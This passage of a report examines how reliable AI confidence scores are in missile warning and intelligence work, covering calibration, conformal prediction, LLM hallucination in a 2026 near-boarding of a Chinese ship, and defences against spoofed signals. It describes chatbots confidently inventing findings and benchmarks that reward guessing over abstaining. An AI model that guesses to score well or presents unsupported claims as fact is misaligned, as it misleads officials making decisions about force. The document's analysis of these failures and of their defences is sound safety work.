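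In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) consider using a detector's internal features more promising than relying on its confidence scores, because in their tests the features carried information about changed conditions that the scores missed. Whether this approach leads to better-calibrated scores remains open.

The method can catch a misleading input only if it looks unusual to the network. A harmless signal with the same features as a missile will pass the check, and so will a good spoof of a familiar launch. But a real attack might well be flagged as unfamiliar, because nobody has recorded one. The flag is a reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't indicate whether the track is dangerous.

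With abstention, engineers set a minimum confidence or a maximum distance from the training data, and the system refers any case outside that limit to people instead of classifying it. If the system's mistakes are concentrated among low-confidence cases, referring a small share of cases removes a large share of the errors, but abstention based on confidence cannot catch an error with a high score.

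Referral also needs a person who can judge a track better than the machine in the time available. The crew at Buckley has only a minute or two, so many referrals at once could leave it with the original problem and less time to solve it. A war that made many tracks unfamiliar could cause such a surge.

### Conformal prediction and the missing attacks

Conformal prediction is attractive for safety-critical work because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system gives a list of classes that should contain the right one, instead of a single class and a percentage. The list might be "missile", "missile or fire", or every class the system can assign, and a longer list means more uncertainty.

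*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For each example in a calibration set, engineers subtract the score of the true class from 1. A real missile that the detector scored at 70% gets 0.3, so a high number means the detector gave the true class a low score. They sort these numbers from low to high. For a 90% guarantee with 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th number, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that number is 0.8, then for a new track the system lists every class that scores at least 20%.

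The list will then contain the true class at least 90% of the time on average, even if the detector is poor, though a poor detector will produce longer lists. The guarantee requires new tracks to be statistically interchangeable with those in the calibration set, and a war could easily break that condition.

Another problem is that the guarantee holds only on average, so it can fail for a rare class. With 1,200 false tracks for each real one, a system could leave "missile" off the list for every real missile and still be correct for 1,200 of every 1,201 tracks, or 99.92%, which would satisfy a 99.9% guarantee. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* found a milder form of this problem in software that searches for promising drug molecules, where the standard method included the correct label for molecules in the rarer class less often than guaranteed.

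The remedy is a separate threshold for each class, calculated only from examples of that class. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the minimum number of examples as

n = 1/α − 1

where α is the share of cases the system may miss. For a 99.9% guarantee, α is 0.001 and n is 999. The reason is that a new attack is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of itself and the n earlier ones, from the easiest to recognise to the hardest. Even if engineers set the threshold at the hardest earlier attack, the new one has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being harder still. That chance falls to 1 in 1,000 only with 999 earlier attacks.

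Nobody has recorded even one example of an attack. When a class has too few examples, the method sets its threshold to infinity, which puts the class on every list. The system would meet its guarantee of never overlooking an attack, but only by listing "attack" as a possibility for every cloud and gas flare.

A guarantee is feasible, however, for the class "missile launch". At about five real launches a month, satellites would record 999 in less than 17 years, and the archives may already hold more. The guarantee would apply only to launches like those in the archive. Engineers could also calibrate on 999 simulated attacks, but the guarantee would then apply only to simulated attacks.

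*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that the guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give poor coverage even if it is full-sized. With 999 examples, there is about a 37% chance that the system misses more than 1 case in 1,000, and about a 14% chance that it misses more than 2 in 1,000.

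Researchers have tried to set thresholds with fewer examples. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) groups similar classes so that they can share a threshold. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) uses the trained model's own parameters to set thresholds for classes with no calibration examples. This method keeps the guarantee on average across classes but provides none for an individual class. Grouping attacks with test launches would give engineers plenty of examples, but it would assume that the two look alike to the detector, which critics of AI in early warning dispute.

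### What happens to the scores when conditions change

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. They tested networks trained to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. The table gives the median ECE and the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the cases exceeded.

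| Method | Median ECE | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7% | 11.0% |

Every method helped, but only the ensemble remained moderately accurate under the harsher distortions. In predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling slightly raised the median expected calibration error, from 9.7% to 11.3%. In a test that mixed DNA sequences from known and unknown bacteria, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right, even with the best method.

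Artificial distortions may not represent the changes detectors face in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with mostly natural changes, such as a new hospital scanner or cameras in a new region. Ensembles were again among the most effective methods. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, had much better calibration than models trained from scratch. Ensembles of models that started from a foundation model gave the best overall results.

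For single models, they found that adding photographs of unrelated textures to the calibration set, equal to about a tenth of its size, made scores under changed conditions more accurate on every task. A missile-warning team could try the same with recordings of anything its sensors pick up. But the texture photographs often made scores on familiar data less accurate, and they tended to make ensembles' scores worse. Newer methods designed for changed conditions did not consistently beat the simpler ones.

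*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents a new method and reports that it has a lower ECE than most rival methods at every strength of distortion on two standard image tests. These are the developers' own results, and the survey by Roschewitz and colleagues is a reason to wait for trials on natural changes.

In the most relevant recent test, Lehmann and colleagues compared 16 image models on sorting satellite and aerial images by land use and similar classes. Some models had been trained on satellite or aerial images and the others on ordinary photographs. On clear images, average accuracy was about 84% and the ECE was under 4%. The researchers then added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five strengths. At the middle strength of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%. Confidence fell much less, so the ECE rose to 40% for models trained on satellite or aerial images and 24% for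 the others.

None of the three remedies they tried restored the scores:

- Temperature scaling, calibrated on clear images, left the ECE of the satellite and aerial models at 40%.
- Ensembles of five helped somewhat at the middle strength. For one model, the ensemble raised the ECE at the highest.
- A Gaussian process, a statistical model that replaces the network's last layer and estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 4% to 11%.

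Lehmann and colleagues' ensemble result looks worse than those of Ovadia and Roschewitz, probably because their ensemble was of a weaker kind. Lehmann and colleagues trained five versions of only the final layer, all on the features of one fixed model. If cloud corrupted those features, all five versions received the same bad data. The earlier studies combined whole networks. This suggests that engineers building a warning system should vary as much of the model as is practical across the ensemble, and ideally the training data too, as Higgins proposes.

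The models' calibration on clear images also said almost nothing about which would be best calibrated under cloud. Ranking the 16 models on clear images and again under middle-strength cloud gave a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A military buyer who picked the best-calibrated detector on peacetime data could easily end up with one of the worst in a war. Scarce training data also changed the ranking. Calibration was generally worst when the models had few training examples, which could matter for a new type of missile with only a handful of recorded flights.

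Almost every model became more overconfident as the images got worse, and missile-warning models probably would too. These percentages do not apply to missile warning, however, because the clouds and noise were artificial, the models had fixed features, and detecting a hot, moving plume is simpler than classifying landscapes.

Fewer public tests have covered time series, the kind of data in a missile track. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor replacement, recalibration and the seasons among the causes of shift. The new processing software at Buckley could cause a similar shift for a filter trained on older tracks. The closest test with real sensor readings is the gamma-ray study by Lalor and colleagues, in which adapting the networks to unlabelled real measurements closed most of the gap between confidence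 and accuracy. Confidence scores can therefore become more reliable again if engineers have data from the new conditions, but they would have no time to collect it during an attack.

In sensor fusion, a bad confidence estimate can spoil good data from another sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026), a system for self-driving vehicles, gives less weight to readings with a higher estimated uncertainty. The standard rule weights each reading by 1 ÷ (its estimated error)². Suppose an infrared model locates an object with an estimated error of 1 kilometre and a radar locates it with an estimated error of 3 kilometres. The infrared reading gets 90% of the weight, and the combined position has an estimated error of 0.95 kilometres, lower than that of either reading. If smoke has thrown the infrared reading off by 20 kilometres, the combined position will be badly wrong, but its estimated error will still be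 0.95 kilometres. A fusion system therefore needs well-calibrated inputs even if no officer sees the confidence scores.

### Ranking tracks or stating a probability

A confidence score can still be useful if it isn't a true probability. If real missiles generally score higher than clouds, a crew can look at the highest-scoring tracks first, whether the top score is 99% or 70%. The base-rate correction lowers every score without changing the order, so it doesn't affect this use. The gamma-ray networks also tended to give lower scores when they were wrong, so an analyst could have used the scores to decide which samples to measure again.

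Guo and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector is unsure, and that a hospital should pass uncertain diagnoses to a doctor. In missile warning, this kind of referral would help most in routine work, where there are more than 6,500 possible events a month to review and a poor ranking mostly wastes time.

But the ranking can become unreliable along with the percentages. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by removing the tenth of cases in which each model was least confident. On clear images, accuracy on the remaining cases improved. As cloud and noise increased, the improvement shrank to zero, and under heavy noise accuracy fell slightly for a few models. The scores were therefore most useful for choosing which cases to refer when the models already made few errors.

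The stronger objection applies when a score is shown to people who must decide how to respond, rather than used only to sort alerts. A percentage next to the word "missile" looks like the probability of a missile, and a leader with six minutes to decide is unlikely to ask what mix of training data it depends on. Officers disbelieved the false alarms of 1960 and 1983 despite their very high stated confidence, so people do not always take such figures at face value. But those systems were new, and a crew whose detector has been right for years would have less reason to doubt it.

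DIU wants scored alerts that can feed automated workflows, where another program will use the score without checking its reliability. The program would typically compare the score with a fixed limit and act on the result. If distribution shift pushes the scores of false tracks above that limit, the comparison will not reveal the error.

There is therefore a fairly strong case for using scores to sort routine tracks, provided that low-scoring tracks remain visible and someone regularly checks a sample of them. The case for showing a raw percentage to NORAD's crew or the president is weak, especially in a crisis, when the tests give the most reason to expect overconfidence.

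### What a display could show instead

A display could replace the percentage with a count of past results. For the highest band in the calibration table above, it would read "Of 50 earlier tracks with a score this high, 30 were missiles." Unlike a percentage, the count shows how small the sample is. If a detector had given such a high score only three times, and all three tracks were missiles, the display would show "3 of 3" instead of 99%. It should also state the conditions in which the tracks were recorded, for example that all 50 date from peacetime.

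The wording of a detector's report should also match what the detector has learned. A model trained on test launches can report that a track resembles a missile launch, but it has no basis for reporting an attack.

The display could show the strength of the evidence separately from the base rate, which is how common missiles are among the tracks the detector sees. If a detector trained on equal numbers of missiles and other tracks gives an accurate score of 99%, a missile is 99 times as likely as something else to produce such a signal. That figure, the likelihood ratio, does not depend on how common missiles are. Officers could combine it with their own estimate of how likely a launch was that day, and the display could show the result for a calm day and for a crisis. Showing two results that differ by a factor of a hundred would be less convenient than showing one, but more honest.

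Other useful information needs no percentage. The screen could show which other explanations the detector cannot rule out, whether a separate check found the track unfamiliar, and whether radar has confirmed the track, cannot yet detect it because it is still below the horizon, or has searched and found nothing. If the track is unfamiliar, it is probably safest to show no score and note that the detector has no performance record in such conditions.

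Crews could not read all of this in two minutes, so designers would have to choose what to show and test that choice on crews under time pressure. They can easily set one limit in advance, on the highest confidence a display may show. After 200 correct alerts and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, by the usual 95% standard, so a display with that record should not show 99.9%.

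## Language models that invent findings

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September, in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

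The story rests on unnamed sources. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that preparations had reached an advanced stage. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the headquarters in Hawaii that supplied the underlying intelligence, responded to CNN's questions. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is a judgement rather than a statement of fact, since a boarding party that found nothing might have caused only a diplomatic dispute.

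CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Other outlets' summaries differ on how the chatbot obtained secret intercepts. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst supplied them, while Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* says the chatbot combined public information with intercepts held by the government. If the chatbot could search secret government records itself, it was presumably an official system and may have selected the evidence itself. Some retellings exaggerate, such as TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, whose headline says nuclear arms were on board, although CNN's sources described only components.

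### Where a check could have stopped the error

The trouble began when the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, and got a wrong identification. Nobody has disclosed whether the chatbot expressed any doubt. It may have invented a cargo or misread an ambiguous entry. Many parts for a nuclear programme also have ordinary uses, so pumps, valves or aluminium tubes on a manifest could be for either.

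Checking against the manifest might have exposed the error at once. The analyst either did not check or checked and missed the problem.

The analyst then used AI a second time, to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report. This removed a reason for caution, because the findings no longer looked like a chatbot's answer. Military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as reliable, Ynetnews notes. Shanahan's proposal that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in assessments behind nuclear options is aimed at this step. Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they looked closely, so the report either carried no such disclosure or carried one that they had overlooked.

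Nothing then stopped the report from circulating. US officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations. Different offices use different tools under different safety standards. The checks this report went through are unknown, as TechRadar points out, but planners were preparing the boarding before anyone had traced the claim to its source.

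Only the last check worked, in which more experienced analysts examined the underlying information. A ship moves slowly enough to leave time for that kind of review, but a missile-warning crew has only a minute or two.

The low base rate was another reason for doubt. If one cargo in 10,000 contains parts for nuclear weapons, a chatbot that wrongly flags one harmless cargo in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms for every real find, even if it misses none.

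### Why language models make things up

A language model learns from an enormous collection of text to predict what comes next. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace hallucination to facts that the model cannot infer from any pattern and to tests that reward guessing.

Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from anything else. If the training text mentions a birthday once or never, the model has learned only that the answer should be a date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

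Their proof compares two tasks, producing statements and sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the second task if a program accepts the statements to which the model assigns a high enough probability. For a model whose probabilities broadly match its training text, the two error rates are then related:

share of invalid statements produced ≥ about 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

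A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones. For facts without a pattern, the expected hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things that appeared only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed.

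The cargo of one ship on one voyage is this type of fact, and it probably appears nowhere in a model's training text. Without a clear manifest, the model can rely only on general associations. In text about a war over Iran's nuclear programme, "Chinese ship" and "nuclear components" may well appear together often enough to make a false identification look likely. This explanation of the error is plausible, but nobody outside the military can test it.

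The proof covers models that have completed only their first stage of training, and it doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use to an analyst.

The theory also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, explains that in their framework a fact is a statement found in the source documents. If a model accurately repeated a false claim from an intelligence file, that would not count as hallucination, but the resulting false alarm would be just as dangerous.

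Companies refine their models after the first stage of training, partly to reduce hallucination. But they also compete on published tests, most of which award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a score on these tests but never lower it, so a model that guesses when it doesn't know will rank above an equally knowledgeable model that admits it. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

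### When an answer is worth giving

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The table shows how the penalty for an error grows and what happens to a model that is 95% sure.

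| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | +0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | +0.50 |
| 99% | 99 | −4.00 |
| 99.9% | 999 | −49.00 |

(The paper gives the cost at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

In the ship's case, the rule uses officials' judgement of the consequences to set a standard of proof. If they think that boarding a Chinese ship by mistake is 99 times as bad as a correct identification is good, a tool should name the cargo only when its confidence is above 99%. Even at 95%, it should decline to name the cargo.

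Somebody still has to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty would ideally match the real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem and the user. The company that trains a chatbot cannot know that an answer about a manifest will lead to a boarding, and the commander who knows the stakes sees only the finished report. An agency could set a threshold for each type of question, with the highest for anything that might lead to the use of force.

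The rule also gives no penalty for "I don't know", although missing a real shipment would be serious. In intelligence work, a question that the model declines to answer should therefore go to a person, so that the main harm is delay.

A threshold helps only if the model's confidence is accurate. At a penalty of 99, a model that is 99.5% confident but right only 80% of the time will answer, and lose an average of 19 points per question. *I-CALM* (2026) studies a version of the scheme that states the rewards and penalties in the instructions to a model that has already been trained. This version would suit a government that buys its models instead of training them.

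### How often current models guess wrong

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing directly. The original version of its test, described in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A right answer adds to the score, a wrong one subtracts the same amount, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. This scoring sets Kalai's confidence threshold at 50%. Scores run from −100 to 100, and the best model scored 4.8 when the company introduced the test.

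Models have improved a lot since then. In October 2026 the company released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which drops questions that had become too easy. Even without them, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 score 48 and 46.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest at 4%. This means that when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 4% of the time, not that 4% of all its answers were wrong.

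The published figures are enough to work out how often two of these models were right and wrong, and how they would score under heavier penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Costs 9 | Costs 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | −130 | −2,100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 4.6% | 54 | 18 | −400 |

Fable answered the most questions correctly of any model tested, but of the questions it did not answer correctly, it answered about two-thirds wrongly. For a question like the one about the ship, Carbon would be the safer choice, although it answered fewer questions correctly. As tested, neither would be worth using at a threshold of 99%. The models were not told about these heavier penalties, and they might decline to answer more often if they were.

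A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, presumably because it declined to answer nearly every question. Argon's score is below the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

The questions test recall of published facts, but the analyst's chatbot had documents to work from. The results are therefore better evidence of how readily models guess than of how often they would misread a manifest.

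### Sources that someone can open

Retrieval is the most common defence. A program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input, and the model cites them in its answer. This deals with the problem of sparse facts, because the training data no longer needs to include information about the cargo.

Retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that search real cases and statutes. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than a general chatbot of the time. Newer models probably do better, but a search can still return passages that do not settle the question, and a model trained to guess will then guess. Kalai and colleagues' analysis also applies to models with retrieval.

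The chatbot in the ship case reached the wrong conclusion even though it had relevant documents. If it had cited the exact line of the manifest, the analyst could have checked the claim quickly. So could anyone who received the report, provided the second AI pass had kept the citation. But a citation only helps with checking if someone opens the source, and some recipients of secret intelligence may not have permission to. For them, the citation mainly makes the claim look better supported.

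Retrieval can also correct human mistakes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators of the February strike on an Iranian school found two central failures: people had missed an analyst's note, and military computer systems did not share data. A tool that found the note and showed it to the planners might have saved the children.

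### Asking the same question again

When a model invents an answer, it often invents a different one the next time, as DeepSeek did with the birthday. Semantic entropy turns this into a measurement. A program asks the model the same question several times, and a language model groups the answers that mean the same thing, so that "pump parts" and "components for a pump" count as one. The program then calculates

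semantic entropy = −sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group × natural logarithm of that share)

If every answer falls into one group, the result is 0. The three birthdays give 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. A system can refer questions with high values to a person.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer had the higher entropy 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for a simpler measure that ignored meaning and 50% for chance. All the models were much weaker than today's, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

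The method misses errors that a model repeats. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, but the correct answer is 1. If nine of the ten answers had been the same, the entropy would have been only 0.33, even though all ten were wrong.

Repeating the question might have exposed the error about the ship, depending on what caused it. If the chatbot had no evidence about the cargo, ten attempts would probably have produced several different answers. If a misleading word in the manifest or an intercept suggested nuclear parts, all ten might have agreed, giving the analyst false reassurance to pass on. This would be a common-cause error, like one shared by several detectors trained on the same recordings. The analyst could have learned more by changing the evidence between attempts. If the chatbot named nuclear parts only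 when the input included one intercept, a person could have examined that intercept.

### Stated confidence and permission to decline

An analyst can also ask the model how sure it is. The answer is a confidence score in words, and like any other score it needs to be checked against past results. The first stage of a model's training does tend to produce good calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's probabilities closely matched its results after that stage, but less well after the reinforcement learning that followed. An analyst normally uses only the finished version. Good calibration is also much easier to achieve for a choice among four options than for a free description of a cargo.

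Asking the chatbot for its confidence might still have helped with the ship if it had answered "60%" and that number had stayed in the report. But using AI a second time to turn the answer into a crisp standard document could easily change "possibly" to "is".

Developers and users can instead get models to abstain, through instructions or training. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested instructions on some older OpenAI models. The models were given 100 questions and no evidence to answer them from. When instructed to abstain, GPT-4o and its smaller version declined all 100, while the older GPT-3.5-turbo still answered 38. In a separate test of 50 items, the same instruction made both GPT-4o models refuse 10% of the questions they could have answered.

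However, a model can more easily decline correctly when the file is empty than when it has documents that seem relevant, as the analyst's chatbot did. In the 50-item test, GPT-3.5-turbo still had trouble with conflicting evidence after the instruction.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to decline to answer and then add a clarification. For intelligence work, the clarification may be more useful than the refusal. If the model says that a manifest lists pumps without specifying their type, the analyst knows what to look up. An analyst who gets only a refusal may be tempted to reword the question until the chatbot answers. Senior intelligence officials told CNN that AI already puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster.

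### A second model as checker

A second model can compare each claim with its source and flag those the source does not support. The theory gives some reason to expect this to work, since producing valid statements is in a sense harder than judging them.

Checkers also make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grading tests may occasionally mark a bluff as correct. Measuring a checker's accuracy requires correctly labelled examples, and *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines the labels in such tests, using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 among other models. Artificial Analysis has tightened its test of legal work by replacing a single model judge with a panel of three. The current version checks every document against its sources and gives no credit for work with a serious hallucination, however good the rest is.

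The main weakness of checking one model with another is again that both can make the same mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 intelligence reports contain an invented finding. If the checker catches 80% of these, 10 get through. But if half of the 50 come from ambiguous wording that misleads both models in the same way, the checker catches only 20 of the other 25, and 30 get through.

The analyst in the ship case used AI twice, but the second time was apparently only to write the report, not to check it. A checking model given the manifest and told to look for the words "nuclear components", or anything equivalent, could have flagged the claim with very little effort. It would have needed the original documents, because a model given only the first model's conclusion can judge little more than whether it sounds plausible. A different company's model would probably share fewer errors with the first,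 though both may have been trained on much of the same text.

None of these tests used intelligence reports, so there is no public basis for estimating how many errors the defences would catch in them. The automated defences are probably most useful for deciding which claims to check first. If a claim could lead to the use of force, a second person should open the source before the report goes out. That would take a few minutes, and it would probably have caught the error in the ship case unless the manifest itself was misleading.

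### How far language models have spread

American intelligence agencies began trying out generative AI several years ago. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, although the government had not yet accredited it.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon later reported that more than 1.3 million people had used it within five months. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promoted the platform as a way to "conduct deep research, format documents, and even analyze video or imagery". The analyst used a chatbot for research and formatting, but it is not known whether this was through GenAI.mil.

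In January 2026 Hegseth announced an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, which aims to give the department's three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models "at all classification levels". He also promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", some of which may be verification rules of the kind missing in the ship case. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes the supply deals that followed, including a reported one for SpaceXAI's Grok in February and others with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May.

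*AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) cites media reports that the military also used Anthropic's Claude in operations against leaders in Venezuela and Iran. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. One of CNN's sources said that hallucinations similar to the ship case had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, though no count of them is public.

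There is no public evidence that a language model helps detect missile launches. The machine learning that the Space Force and its contractors describe works on infrared tracks, and a language model would be a strange choice for analyzing them. The closest thing to such a use is a prototype fusion engine that the Defense Innovation Unit has requested, which would process classified intelligence reports alongside sensor data.

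A false intelligence report could still affect how officers interpret a launch warning by changing how likely they think an attack is. An invented finding about enemy preparations might move an officer from the calm-day estimate in the earlier illustration to the crisis estimate. The same false alarm would then look about 91% likely to be real instead of 1%, even if no AI had processed the satellite data.

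## False signals and the defences against them

As far as is publicly known, no enemy caused the chatbot's error in the ship case. But someone could plant a false finding or feed false signals to the sensors. Which defence works depends mostly on where the deception enters the system.

| Where it enters | What is false | Main defence | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | The object in front of the sensor, such as a decoy | Comparison with other types of sensor | An object that looks right to all of them |
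| The sensor or its data link | The reading that reaches the computer | Authentication of the data | Data from a computer that holds the key |
| The model's input | Small details chosen to mislead the model | Adversarial training and smoothing | Larger changes |
| The training data | The examples the model learns from | Control over who can change them | Bad data from a trusted supplier |
| Open sources | Videos, posts and news that analysts consult | Direct contact with the people shown | A fake that nobody has time to check |

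### Who would want a false attack to appear

None of the five famous false alarms was deliberate, and a nuclear-armed government has little apparent reason to stage one. Making a rival see a missile attack could provoke a real one in return. The tampering alone could be dangerous if the rival discovered it. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, points out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons.

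A more plausible reason for a rival to cause small false alarms is to make people stop trusting the system. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial version of this. A company that relies on a model's confidence scores will monitor them, so an attacker can disturb the scores until the company takes the model out of service. A warning crew might similarly switch off a filter after a run of bad results, or start to discount its alarms.

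Governments also make false nuclear claims to pressure each other. In October 2022, Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises Polina Sinovets's argument that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to spread the claim. In her view, he wanted to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance, and to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew from part of the Kherson region. The campaign targeted governments and the public and didn't involve warning sensors.

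A third party could have a motive to deceive that a rival lacks. A smaller state or an armed group might want two nuclear powers to fight each other, and would escape retaliation if nobody traced the deception to it. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, argues in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that language models increase the number of such actors by greatly reducing the expertise needed to produce false content. The threat is mainly to open sources, because a fake video cannot make an infrared satellite register a launch, and very few groups could put a convincing object in front of one or break into a military data link. A third party would therefore probably also need luck, such as a fake circulating during a real but ambiguous missile test.

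### Hiding a real attack

A government planning a first strike would have a much clearer reason to deceive, because it would want the warning system to miss its missiles or recognise them late. Missiles can also carry decoys to confuse missile defences, but these make a real attack look larger and do not create a false one.

Defences against false signals of attack can make real attacks easier to hide. If a warning system discards any data that show signs of tampering, an opponent could hide a real missile by making genuine data look suspicious. The system should therefore keep suspect data on the screen, and a tampering alert should reduce the crew's confidence in "no attack" as well as in "attack".

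### What authentication proves

Authentication protects the link between a sensor and the computer that uses its data. The two ends share a secret key. The sensor's computer combines the key with each message to calculate a short tag, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed the message, the tags do not match. Without the key, an outsider has practically no chance of guessing a valid tag. Each message also carries a time or a serial number, so the receiver can reject a genuine warning that someone has recorded and sent again.

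A valid authentication tag proves where a message came from, but not that it is true. If a satellite's sensors register sunlit cloud as a launch, the satellite will send a properly authenticated report of a launch. Authentication would probably not have stopped the two computer alarms of 1979 and 1980 either. Both arose inside NORAD's own computers, so the tag might well have been calculated on numbers that were already wrong.

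### Checking sensors against each other

Computers can also check whether readings are physically consistent with each other. Two recent studies give public figures for this kind of defence, but both concern reactor plant sensors, so they are evidence about the methods and not about missile warning.

In *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) used data from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. They simulated an attacker who hides the fact that the reactor is running at high power by making it appear to have shut down. A neural network trained on normal operation predicted the neutron count 5 seconds ahead. The program raised a flag when the difference between the reported and predicted counts, averaged over 5 or 60 seconds, was too large.

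The program correctly classified 93% of the seconds in the attack data. The published figures imply that only about a third of those seconds contained false data, so even a program that never raised a flag would have scored about 66%. The program found 81% of the seconds with false data, and those it missed were mostly at the start of each attack, before the faked power began to fall. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of seconds in normal operation, and about 0.8%, or 29 seconds in every hour, on the main set of normal data.

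Simple rules based on the reactor's physics then separated false data from other oddities. For example, the neutron count should change at the rate a separate signal indicates. In normal operation, at least 98% of the wrongly flagged points broke none of the rules, so applying the rules would have removed those flags. The table shows how often flagged points broke each rule during the attacks.

| Signals the attacker faked | Count against its rate of change | Rod position against rod movement | Rate of change against rod movement |
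|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron count | 100% | 0% | 0% |
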